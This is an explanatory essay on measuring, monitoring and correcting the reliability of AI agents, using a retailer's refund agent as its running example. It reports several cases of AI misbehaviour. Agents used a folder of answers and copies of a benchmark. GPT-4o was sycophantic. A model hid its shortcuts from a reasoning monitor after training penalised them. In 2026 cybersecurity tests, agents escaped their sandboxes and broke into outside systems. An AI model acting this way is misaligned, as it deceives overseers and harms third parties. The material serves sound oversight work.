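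The best model can depend on whether anyone checks the attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra got full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with 9 tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5. Consistency matters more for an agent that pays refunds immediately, because it has only one attempt.

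### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to measure the reliability of agents, and success over repeated runs is only one part of what it covers. It draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

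| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines them | Brier score: 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
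| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations) |

If an agent attempts a task five times, the task scores 1 for consistency of results when all five runs succeed, 0.36 when four do and 0.04 when three do. It also scores 1 when all five fail, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Calibration means that when an agent says it is 80% sure, it is right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task is well calibrated if it gets 70% of them right, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which refunds to check.

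Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

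Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The results differed by dimension:

- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so.
- **Robustness** to tool faults and changed formats was close to the maximum for most models. Rewording the request did more damage, especially on GAIA.
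- **Predictability** improved in part. Newer models were better calibrated, but their discrimination got better on τ-bench and not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, for most models, confidence was no better than chance at picking out the correct answers.
- **Safety** improved, with fewer violations in the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

The last two findings matter for the refund agent because the retailer is worried about incorrect payments and cannot assume that the agent's own confidence will show which cases staff should check.

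The headline finding, that reliability lags behind accuracy, is less secure. The same team publishes its scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, so successive models can be compared. GPT-5.2 was 60.3% accurate and scored 0.81 for overall reliability, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives 79.5% and 0.89. Reliability lagged only slightly here, since GPT-5.5 removed about half of GPT-5.2's inaccuracy and about two fifths of its unreliability. The raw gains, 19 points and 0.08, make the lag look larger because the reliability score had less room to grow. GAIA is better evidence for the claim, since the team found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable there than their predecessors. Those two and Gemini 3.5 Flash are among the newest models in the tracker, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

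Leaving accuracy out also allows an agent to score well on other measures while failing most of its tasks. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, that older model completed only 20.5% of the tasks but scored 0.74 for consistency and 0.98 for robustness. It was not reliable in the ordinary sense. Rabanser and colleagues accept that they are not measuring the classical probability of working without failure, because they think failure, operating conditions and the mix of tasks are still too poorly defined for AI agents in general. A retailer can define all three for an agent that does one job, so it can set a failure rate as its target and use the twelve metrics to investigate why the agent misses it.

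Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and their safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. Where they could, they also set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests. The sample is also small for judging severe failures. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs, and even if none had a severe failure, the rule of three would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%.

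They made safety a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere cannot offset, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would lose almost nothing in an overall average. They were right to separate safety, but their safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of runs gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a violation of the lowest severity in 4% of runs. The retailer should look at the number of severe violations as well as the score.

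### Does greater capability make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that even a very capable model needs separate testing for reliability unless it is perfectly accurate. Of two models with the same imperfect accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can find and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

The best evidence for the objection comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 467 long tasks that involve calls to other software. The leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when all five runs had to succeed, while the smaller gpt-5.4-mini's fell by 26.3. Nearly every model could do most of the tasks at least once in five tries, so the leading models' main advantage was consistency. This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues' finding about small models, probably because their measure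 counts a weak model as consistent if it fails the same tasks every time.

Greater capability seems to make models more consistent on tasks well within their ability. On the harder business tasks, Claude Opus 5 still lost 19 points over 20 runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a Claude Sonnet agent, which passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

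The objection is weaker still for rare failures. An agent that is right 99.99% of the time would make about two mistakes a month at the retailer, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes are. None of these benchmarks has enough tasks to reveal a severe failure that happens once in 100,000 requests. A better model may well have fewer such failures, but the retailer would still need either a guard against them or a great many test cases to confirm it.

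### How scores can mislead

Any target gives people a reason to meet it without improving reliability. The refund team could reach 99.5% by recording late refunds as still in progress. If there were no limit on needless hand-overs, it could also get there by passing every difficult request to staff. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that organisations could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

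Agents can also find shortcuts. When the Princeton team inspected its GAIA tests, it found that the agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers. Many agents had also gone straight to websites that host copies of the test. The team blocked access to both and reran the evaluation. It also corrected its consistency formula after four readers pointed out that the earlier version gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed.

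Some defences are fairly simple. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Li and colleagues check the company's records as well as the agent's account of what it did. The retailer could do both. It would also help if nobody whose bonus depends on the total decided what counts as a failure.

### When agents share a model

Suppose the retailer adds a second agent, running on the same model, to check every decision, and each agent alone gets 1% of requests wrong. Multiplying the two error rates, which assumes independent errors, gives two undetected mistakes a month. The correct formula is

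P(both wrong) = P(agent wrong) × P(checker wrong, given that the agent is wrong)

and the last term may be far higher than 1%. Imagine that the model handles 98% of requests perfectly but gets the other 2% wrong half the time, perhaps because they involve purchases in a foreign currency. Each agent is still wrong on 1% of requests overall. On the difficult ones, both are wrong a quarter of the time even if their errors there are independent, so both are wrong on 0.5% of all requests. That is 100 undetected mistakes a month instead of two, which is the retailer's entire error budget.

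The arithmetic is the same as for repeated runs, where uneven difficulty raised the chance of five successes from 59% to 66%. When agents share weaknesses, multiplying their individual rates underestimates the reliability of a chain in which every step has to succeed, but overestimates reliability when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together. Without evidence about how often the agent and the checker fail on the same cases, the retailer can't rule out that the checker misses every mistake the agent makes, which would leave the error rate at 1%.

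A checker from a different supplier should help. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity makes systems more reliable, but they say it is very hard to work out by how much. The retailer can at least measure the overlap in errors by collecting 200 decisions that the agent got wrong and counting how many the checker misses. The retailer can also give the checker information that the agent did not have. Pan and colleagues recommend asking whether each added agent contributes independent evidence or only reprocesses what the others have seen. A simple query of the payment records for an earlier refund on the same order might catch more duplicates than a second model reading the same conversation.

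### The reliability case

The retailer can now put its targets, its test results, the guard and any checker into a reliability case. Pan and colleagues fill one in for the self-driving tests in California and recommend writing one before giving any system more autonomy. With their headings, the refund agent's case might look like this, with invented results:

| Part | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide refund requests under the current policy, pay up to £200 and pass larger claims to staff |
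| Operating conditions | Requests in English about UK orders, including the January rush and customers who try to cheat |
| Definition of failure | Ordinary: wrong payment or wrong refusal. Severe: opening another customer's file |
| Measures | Wrong decisions per 1,000 requests, severe failures per 100,000, success on five repeated runs |
| Test evidence | 4 errors in 2,000 past requests, 3,000 impersonation attempts with no wrong file opened, review of the guard's code |
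| Monitoring | Who counts failures after launch, and how |
| Limits and expiry | No evidence for requests in Welsh. Expires if the model, instructions, returns policy or payment software changes |

With four errors in 2,000 requests, the agent's error rate is below about 0.46% with 95% confidence, which supports the 99.5% target. With six errors, the agent would look just as good to most people, but the upper limit would be about 0.59%, above the 0.5% that the target allows.

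The table is only an outline, and the case also needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the more useful claim that people want to draw from it. The retailer measured that no impersonator in its tests got the agent to open the wrong file, but it wants to claim that customers' data are safe. To do so, it has to argue that real impersonators are no more inventive than the ones in the test, which is doubtful. Bloomfield and Rushby want such doubts written into the case and either answered or openly accepted as remaining risks. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in this process, because people who write a case usually want the system to be approved.

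They know of no modern aircraft accident that happened because engineers failed to check the system properly against its safety requirements. The failures they describe came from the requirements themselves or from the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them. For the retailer, this suggests that the rows on operating conditions and the definition of failure deserve at least as much scrutiny as the test results.

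The expiry entry is easy to forget once it is written. This reliability case would have expired on Monday, when the retailer extended its returns period, but the policy team may never have heard of the case.

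## Monitoring in use and control of changes

If nobody tells the agent's engineers about the new returns period, they have to find out from the agent's decisions. How soon they find and fix the problem depends on what the software records, how many decisions staff check, how many errors trigger an alarm, and whether anyone has the authority to step in. The retailer's deliberate changes, such as moving to a new model, need the same attention because each one makes some of the earlier evidence out of date.

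### What to log

Pan and colleagues want the record of each task to include the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, the tools it used, the permission checks, any human intervention and the effects outside the system. For a refund, the log would hold the version of the model and its instructions, the files the agent opened, the returns period it applied, the payment, and any later correction by staff. The returns period is probably the easiest of these to leave out, but without it an engineer who saw refusals rise would have to guess why.

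Software can monitor some signals on every request. It can turn incoming messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and compare this week's with last month's. The comparison would reveal a product recall, for example, because hundreds of customers would begin writing about the same toaster. Speakers at a webinar covered in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) warned that drift in embeddings can lead to significant errors. Software can also track how often the agent hands a case over, how often staff reverse its decisions, and how many incidents occur, weighted by severity.

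Neither kind of signal would reliably reveal the forgotten update. Customers send the same sort of messages as before, and the agent refuses a slightly larger share of them, which could also happen if more people were returning things late. The right answer has changed, so someone has to compare the agent's decisions with the current policy.

### Reviewing a sample

The agent makes about 4,600 decisions a week. Suppose staff review 400 of them, chosen at random, and raise an alarm if they find six or more errors. If p is the agent's error rate and its errors are independent, the chance of an alarm in any one week is

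P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(400, k) p^k (1 − p)^(400 − k), summed over k = 0 to 5

At the normal error rate of 0.5%, reviewers find two errors a week on average. The chance of finding six or more, which triggers the alarm, is about 1.6%, so a false alarm occurs about once every 60 weeks. If the error rate doubles to 1%, the chance of an alarm rises to only 21% a week, and the retailer waits 4.7 weeks on average to learn of the problem. By then the agent has made about 107 wrong decisions on top of its usual ones, which is more than the error budget for a whole month.

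Changing the threshold improves one of these figures and worsens the other:

| Errors that raise the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a doubling | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 62 |
| 6 | 61 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 107 |
| 7 | 227 weeks | 9.1 weeks | 210 |

The right choice depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. If it takes up an engineer's morning, the retailer should probably choose five. If it closes the refund service for a day, seven may be better.

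The retailer can get slightly fewer false alarms and slightly faster detection by including errors from earlier weeks. Each week it adds the new errors to a running tally and subtracts three, never letting the tally fall below zero. It raises the alarm when the tally reaches four. This gives a false alarm about once in 86 weeks and catches a doubling in errors after about 4.2 weeks. Two bad weeks in a row can trigger the alarm even if neither would have done so alone.

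Large changes are much easier to catch. If 3% of requests fall between the old returns deadline and the new one, reviewers will find about 14 errors in the first full week after the change, and the alarm is almost certain to go off. The agent will still have wrongly refused about 140 customers. This works only if the reviewers know the new policy, because a reviewer who compares each decision with the agent's outdated instructions will find nothing wrong.

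Random samples are also of little use for rare, severe failures. If the agent opens the wrong customer's file once in 100,000 requests, the weekly sample will include a case about once every 250 weeks. For these failures the retailer has to rely on the guard on its file store. It can also have staff review more of the unusual or expensive refunds, but it should keep these separate from the random sample, because a failure rate calculated from suspicious cases would be much too high.

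Sampling also makes the error budget less exact. In a normal month, reviewers see about 9 of the agent's 100 or so mistakes, and an estimate scaled up from 9 can easily be a third too high or too low. A manager should therefore not treat a rise in the estimate from 100 one month to 110 the next as a decline in reliability.

### Acting on what the records show

Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses as the risk becomes more severe, from extra logging, to pausing the agent or asking a person to confirm, to blocking the action or isolating the whole system. They want actions with effects outside the system, such as payments, to be checked before they are carried out. Fixed rules can block anything plainly forbidden. A second monitor can look for steps that are ordinary individually but together do not fit the task, such as looking up an address, changing it and then issuing a refund.

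If a sample contains six errors, the retailer might give the engineer on duty one working day to find out whether they share a cause, and set the payment limit at £50 in the meantime. If the agent tries to open the wrong file, the retailer might stop it at once. The rules need to name who is responsible for responding, and a deputy, or nobody will deal with a Friday night alarm until Monday. The retailer can then judge the monitoring by how long it takes to detect and contain a problem, how many severe actions it misses and how much time staff lose to false alarms.

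In the summer of 2022, Toronto had good records but apparently no such rules. The city's health department used a Montreal company's model to predict whether two often polluted beaches were safe for swimming. Laboratory tests for the bacterium *E. coli* take about a day, so the city had previously relied on day-old results. It still tested the water daily, so it could check each forecast within about a day. But according to the Toronto Star's *Safe for swimming?* (2022), the forecast overrode the test results, and the department planned to evaluate the model only after the season ended.

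Isabel Fleisher, who worked for a group that monitors water quality, did the comparison in a spreadsheet and found that the forecasts were right less than half the time. The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022) included a later analysis of one of the beaches, Sunnyside. The water there was unsafe on 50 days. The model identified 19 of them, and the beach was open on the other 31. With the old method, the city would have opened it on 23 unsafe days. These figures don't support the department's claim that the model was a significant improvement, though they don't prove that the old method was better, since a difference of eight days could be partly luck.

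A simple alarm based on missed unsafe days would have gone off early. The model's developer advertised an average accuracy of 90%. If the model had caught 90% of unsafe days, and those days were independent, the chance of its missing five or more of the first ten would have been about 1 in 600. At its actual rate, it would miss about six of ten. Sunnyside had ten unsafe days in roughly three weeks, so the city could have had strong evidence against the model before the end of June. Pollution tends to last more than a day after a storm, so a run of misses is less surprising than the 1 in 600 figure suggests, but another week or two of results would have settled the question.

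According to AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, city officials never checked how the model performed over the summer, though this may be slightly too strong. Fleisher told The Information that the manager in charge acknowledged problems with the predictions in mid-July. The department seems to have known that the model was making mistakes but not to have decided how many were acceptable. In August, five days after the Toronto Star published its report, officials discovered that the model had been using faulty weather data for Sunnyside.

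The department said in its defence that staff made the final decision about each beach, but the posted flags never differed from the model's forecasts. It helps to log how often people overrule a system, because a human check adds nothing when the system is often wrong and nobody ever overrules it.

The City of Toronto went back to laboratory tests at all its beaches in 2023 while it worked on improving the model. The Windsor-Essex County Health Unit, also in Ontario, uses a similar model in addition to water sampling, as its *Predictive Modeling Program* explains. It compared the 2025 forecasts with measured bacteria levels and published a correlation of 0.46 in its *February 2026 Board of Health Meeting* (2026). The forecasts therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in bacteria levels. The model may not be much better than Toronto's, but the people relying on it can find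 out how good it is because the health unit published the comparison.

### Failures per mile and per request

Toronto's figures are easy to interpret because every day counts once. In most systems, the amount of use varies, so a count of failures means little unless it is compared with use. Suppose the retailer gets 50 complaints from 20,000 requests in November and 80 from 35,000 in January. Complaints have gone up by 60%, but the rate has fallen from 2.5 to 2.3 per thousand requests.

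Pan and colleagues' analysis of the 479 disengagements in California shows how much difference this makes. They modelled the number for each company as

Expected disengagements in month t = e^(α + βt) × miles driven in month t

Here α sets the company's starting rate, and β is the trend. If β is negative, the rate per mile is falling. These are their results:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month | Distinguishable from no change? |
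|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo would have ranked last by number of disengagements, but it had the lowest rate per mile because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with about 98,000 for Zoox.

Dividing by miles is still not enough to establish a trend. For Waymo, a fall of 2.1% a month adds up to nearly 40% over the two years of tests. But when the error margin is widened to account for the scatter in the monthly figures, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

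The figures are too old to show how safe any company's cars are now, and they were always an imperfect measure of safety. A human driver decides when to take over, so a cautious driver produces more disengagements, and a dangerous manoeuvre is not counted if the driver does not react. Differences in routes could also explain part of the gap between companies.

If the refund agent's weekly errors varied twice as much as independent errors would, then under a standard model of clustered counts, the six-error alarm would go off falsely about every 16 weeks instead of every 60. The team would need to raise the threshold or accept more false alarms. It should also check whether the mix of requests has changed. If January's requests are mostly for unwanted presents in unopened boxes, which are easy to handle, the error rate may fall without any improvement in the agent.

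### Releasing a new version

Change control is the routine an organisation follows when it alters a live system. The retailer gives each combination of model, instructions and tools a version number, so that engineers can trace a logged failure to the version that was running. Before a new version goes live, they rerun the tests that the change might affect. They then send it a small share of requests and increase the share if all goes well, keeping the old version ready in case they need to switch back. Someone has the authority to stop the release at any stage.

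Each of these steps is harder with a language model than with ordinary software. Engineers can often trace which parts of a program depend on a line of code, but they have no way to do this for a sentence in the model's instructions. Asking the agent to be friendlier might also make it more generous with refunds. It is therefore safer to rerun all the quick tests after every change, even tests that seem unrelated to it.

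A small first stage in a staged release limits the damage from a bad version and exposes gross faults, but it will not reveal a moderate decline. If the new version handles 5% of requests, it makes about 230 decisions a week. Even if staff review every one, a doubling of the error rate would mean two errors a week instead of one, which they could not distinguish from chance variation.

Switching back to the old version (a rollback) does not undo the decisions the bad version has already made. The retailer cannot easily recover refunds it paid by mistake, and customers who were wrongly refused may have thrown away their receipts. So the rollback plan should include finding and correcting those decisions, which is possible only if the log records which version made each one.

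Some changes come from outside the engineering team. The retailer can ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and notice of any replacement, and it can run the same old cases every morning to see whether the answers change. Pan and colleagues list errors on such "sentinel" cases among the signals of drift. The routine should also cover the policy team's changes. If an engineer must confirm that the agent has a new returns period before anyone can publish it, the forgotten update becomes much less likely.

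### When the servers change

A supplier can fail to notice that its own service has got worse. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers degraded the answers of its Claude models. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains in unusual detail why its engineers took so long to find the faults.

On 5 August, an error began sending 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers meant for much longer texts. In a weekly sample of 400 refund decisions, that would be about three requests, and the agent might well decide all of them correctly. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users whose requests had gone to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again, so some got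 repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Meanwhile, two more faults had appeared in the last week of August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other appeared after engineers removed a workaround, added in December 2024, for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. They believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. Old workarounds are part of a system's configuration, so removing one calls for the same tests as any other change.

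Anthropic already ran benchmarks, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. But its evaluations were too noisy to pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong, unless the user had submitted them as feedback. Relaxing those rules would have weakened protection for users.

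When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's seemingly routine traffic change. A list of recent changes next to a graph of complaints would have made the connection easier to spot, although the effects of several changes made close together would still have been hard to separate. Engineers deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and committed to running quality checks continuously on its live systems.

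For the retailer, this mainly means that its agent could have got worse that August even if the company had changed nothing, because a fixed model version does not guarantee fixed behaviour. The company's weekly sample would probably have missed the fault at 0.8%, but might have caught it at 16% if the degraded answers led to wrong decisions.

### Authority to stop a release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, even though some of its testers had noticed beforehand that something was wrong. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

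OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. The combined version generally did well in the company's evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions.

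None of those figures measured sycophancy, because OpenAI had no release test for it. A reliability engineer would call this a requirement without a test, since OpenAI did have a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave has a whole section on avoiding it.

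OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. The response was quick, but the update had reached everyone before OpenAI had monitored it for even one weekend. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have given a clearer warning, since the results of the small trial had been favourable.

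Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the figures look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. A reasonable objection is that testers often feel uneasy about new versions, and an organisation that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little, including fixes. But in this case the testers' doubts and the figures were about different things. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a trial that measures whether they like the model could easily favour a sycophantic one.

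A practical compromise is to let a doubt delay a release long enough for someone to test whether the doubt is justified. OpenAI could have written some prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea, and counted how often each version approved. At the retailer, the head of customer support might have the right to hold any new version for two working days without giving proof. The release would then go ahead unless a test had found a problem. Someone who answers for complaints should have this right, because the person who wants the new feature has an obvious reason not to delay it.

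An organisation can also stop before it has a model to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

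This is better evidence of a willingness to stop than any written policy, since delay is expensive for a company in a close race. Its effect on safety is harder to judge. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Adler had told Fortune (2026), in response to an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, that he wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, rather than ad hoc decisions by individual companies. A release gate meets that standard best when the company states in advance which results would open it. If the company commits only to a minimum number of weeks, outsiders don't know what has to improve before release.

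### How a signal can be spoiled

Most of these methods assume that a signal keeps its meaning, but it may not if the organisation also trains the model on that signal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake at Google that shows how this happens. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

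Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the model less likely to take shortcuts, but also less likely to mention the ones it took. A team that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement, and its monitor would have become less useful for catching the rest. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

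This was one training run, so the size of the effect may differ in others. Something similar may have weakened OpenAI's user trial. The GPT-4o update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials use the same kind of ratings to judge new versions. A model trained partly to earn approval is likely to do well in a trial that measures approval, even if its answers haven't improved.

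The refund agent could stop flagging difficult cases without any training. Suppose it marks these cases "policy unclear", and an alarm goes off when there are too many of these notes. An engineer tired of the alarms tells the agent to be more decisive. The notes and alarms stop, but the agent is just as likely to get those cases wrong. The retailer would still find the errors in its weekly sample, where staff compare each decision with the returns policy and ignore what the agent wrote about it.

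## Reporting failures and correcting their causes

When reviewers find wrong refusals in the weekly sample, the retailer can pay those customers and correct the agent's instructions, but the same mistake can still happen the next time the policy changes. Engineers try to prevent repeats with a corrective-action loop, also called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). In this loop, staff report a failure, find its causes, make a change and check that it worked.

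### The loop, step by step

Suppose a support worker notices that three customers have complained about refusals that break the new returns policy. She reports the complaints with the order numbers. She doesn't need to know the cause. The form should be short enough to fill in between calls.

An engineer on duty then rates how serious the failure is. The rating should reflect the harm the cause could do as well as the harm already reported. Only three wrong refusals have been reported, but the same cause affects everyone whose claim falls between the old deadline and the new one, which could be 140 people a week. The rating determines how fast the team responds and which managers are told.

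Before fixing anything, the engineer saves the agent's instructions, the model version, the logs of the refused requests and a copy of the returns page. Correcting the instructions first could overwrite the only copy of the faulty text, and rerunning the requests later may not reproduce the failure, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

A search for causes usually finds several. In this case, they were the policy team's mistaken belief about the agent and the lack of an owner for the update. A reviewer could keep asking why indefinitely, so it makes sense to stop at causes the retailer can address. A shared record of the returns period for the website and the agent would remove both causes, but telling the policy team to be more careful would not.

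The team can check the shared record in a few minutes by changing the period in a test copy and sending the agent a request. Other repairs need a count. Suppose the agent has been paying about four duplicate refunds a month, and in the month after a software fix it pays only one. If the fix did nothing and duplicates are independent, the chance of seeing one or none is

P(0 or 1) = e^(−4) × (1 + 4) ≈ 9%

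That is too high to close the case. With two or fewer duplicates over two months, the corresponding chance is about 1.4%, and the retailer can be fairly confident that the fix worked.

A useless fix can also seem to work because teams tend to act after a bad month. If a team changes something only after a month with eight or more duplicates, the next month will have fewer about 95% of the time, even if the change did nothing. The fair comparison is between the month after the change and the long-run average.

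### Blame and near misses

Correcting a failure starts with a report, and people often have reasons not to make one. The support worker may have told forty customers that their refusals were correct before she noticed the problem. If she expects a reprimand, she may quietly fix the three complaints and move on. Many software companies therefore hold blameless reviews, in which reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why their actions seemed sensible at the time. Each repair still has a named owner and a deadline. A company can deal with reckless or dishonest people in a separate process, so that everyone else can speak freely in the review.

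Blame can also end an investigation too early. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's human operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the drive, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. An investigation that stopped there would have led only to replacing the operator.

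*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analysed 48 reports on the crash and found causes throughout Uber. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had no system for monitoring their attention. The software was not designed to predict where a pedestrian outside a crossing was heading. When it detected an emergency, it waited a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Staff who saw a safety problem could not halt the tests. A more attentive operator might have saved Herzberg, but a replacement would have worked the same eight-hour shifts with the same software.

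Police calculated that Herzberg would have got safely past the car if she had had time to walk only 2.1 feet further. The event would then have been a near miss, one that could have caused harm but did not. The car and the company would have had the same faults, and a report could have exposed them without a death.

Near misses are also more common than accidents, so they reveal trends sooner. Suppose the refund agent tries to open the wrong customer's file 20 times a month, and the guard on the file store stops 99 attempts in 100. The retailer would have a breach about once every five months, too rarely to show whether a repair has helped. But if the attempts fall to 10 in the month after a repair, a drop that large would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. Near misses are useful in this way only if attempts and breaches have the same causes. If breaches happen mainly when the guard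 is switched off for maintenance, the number of blocked attempts won't help much in predicting them.

Managers also have to be careful about what they reward. A rise in near-miss reports may mean that staff have become more willing to report, and a bonus for fewer reports would soon end that willingness.

### The cybersecurity tests of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had affected real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Developers run these tests to learn how well a model can break into computers, so they give it a simulated target and switch off some of its safeguards. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulation.

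OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at OpenAI had already noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. The leaders who handled the response in July did not know about the board or what it meant.

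According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared software service until it failed. Responders found that the agents had taken control of the service. The responders closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. After the repair, the first attempts to reach the internet failed, but on 8 July agents found another way. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

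The repair fixed the failure the responders had seen, so a check that only retried the old route would have passed. But the responders had treated the problem as a security fault in one service, and the agents still had a reason to look outside the test. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents stuck on hard tasks may also have run for longer and had more time to find the board, which could explain part of the difference.

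OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The tests used an environment from Irregular, a security testing firm. The models had internet access, although they had been told they did not.

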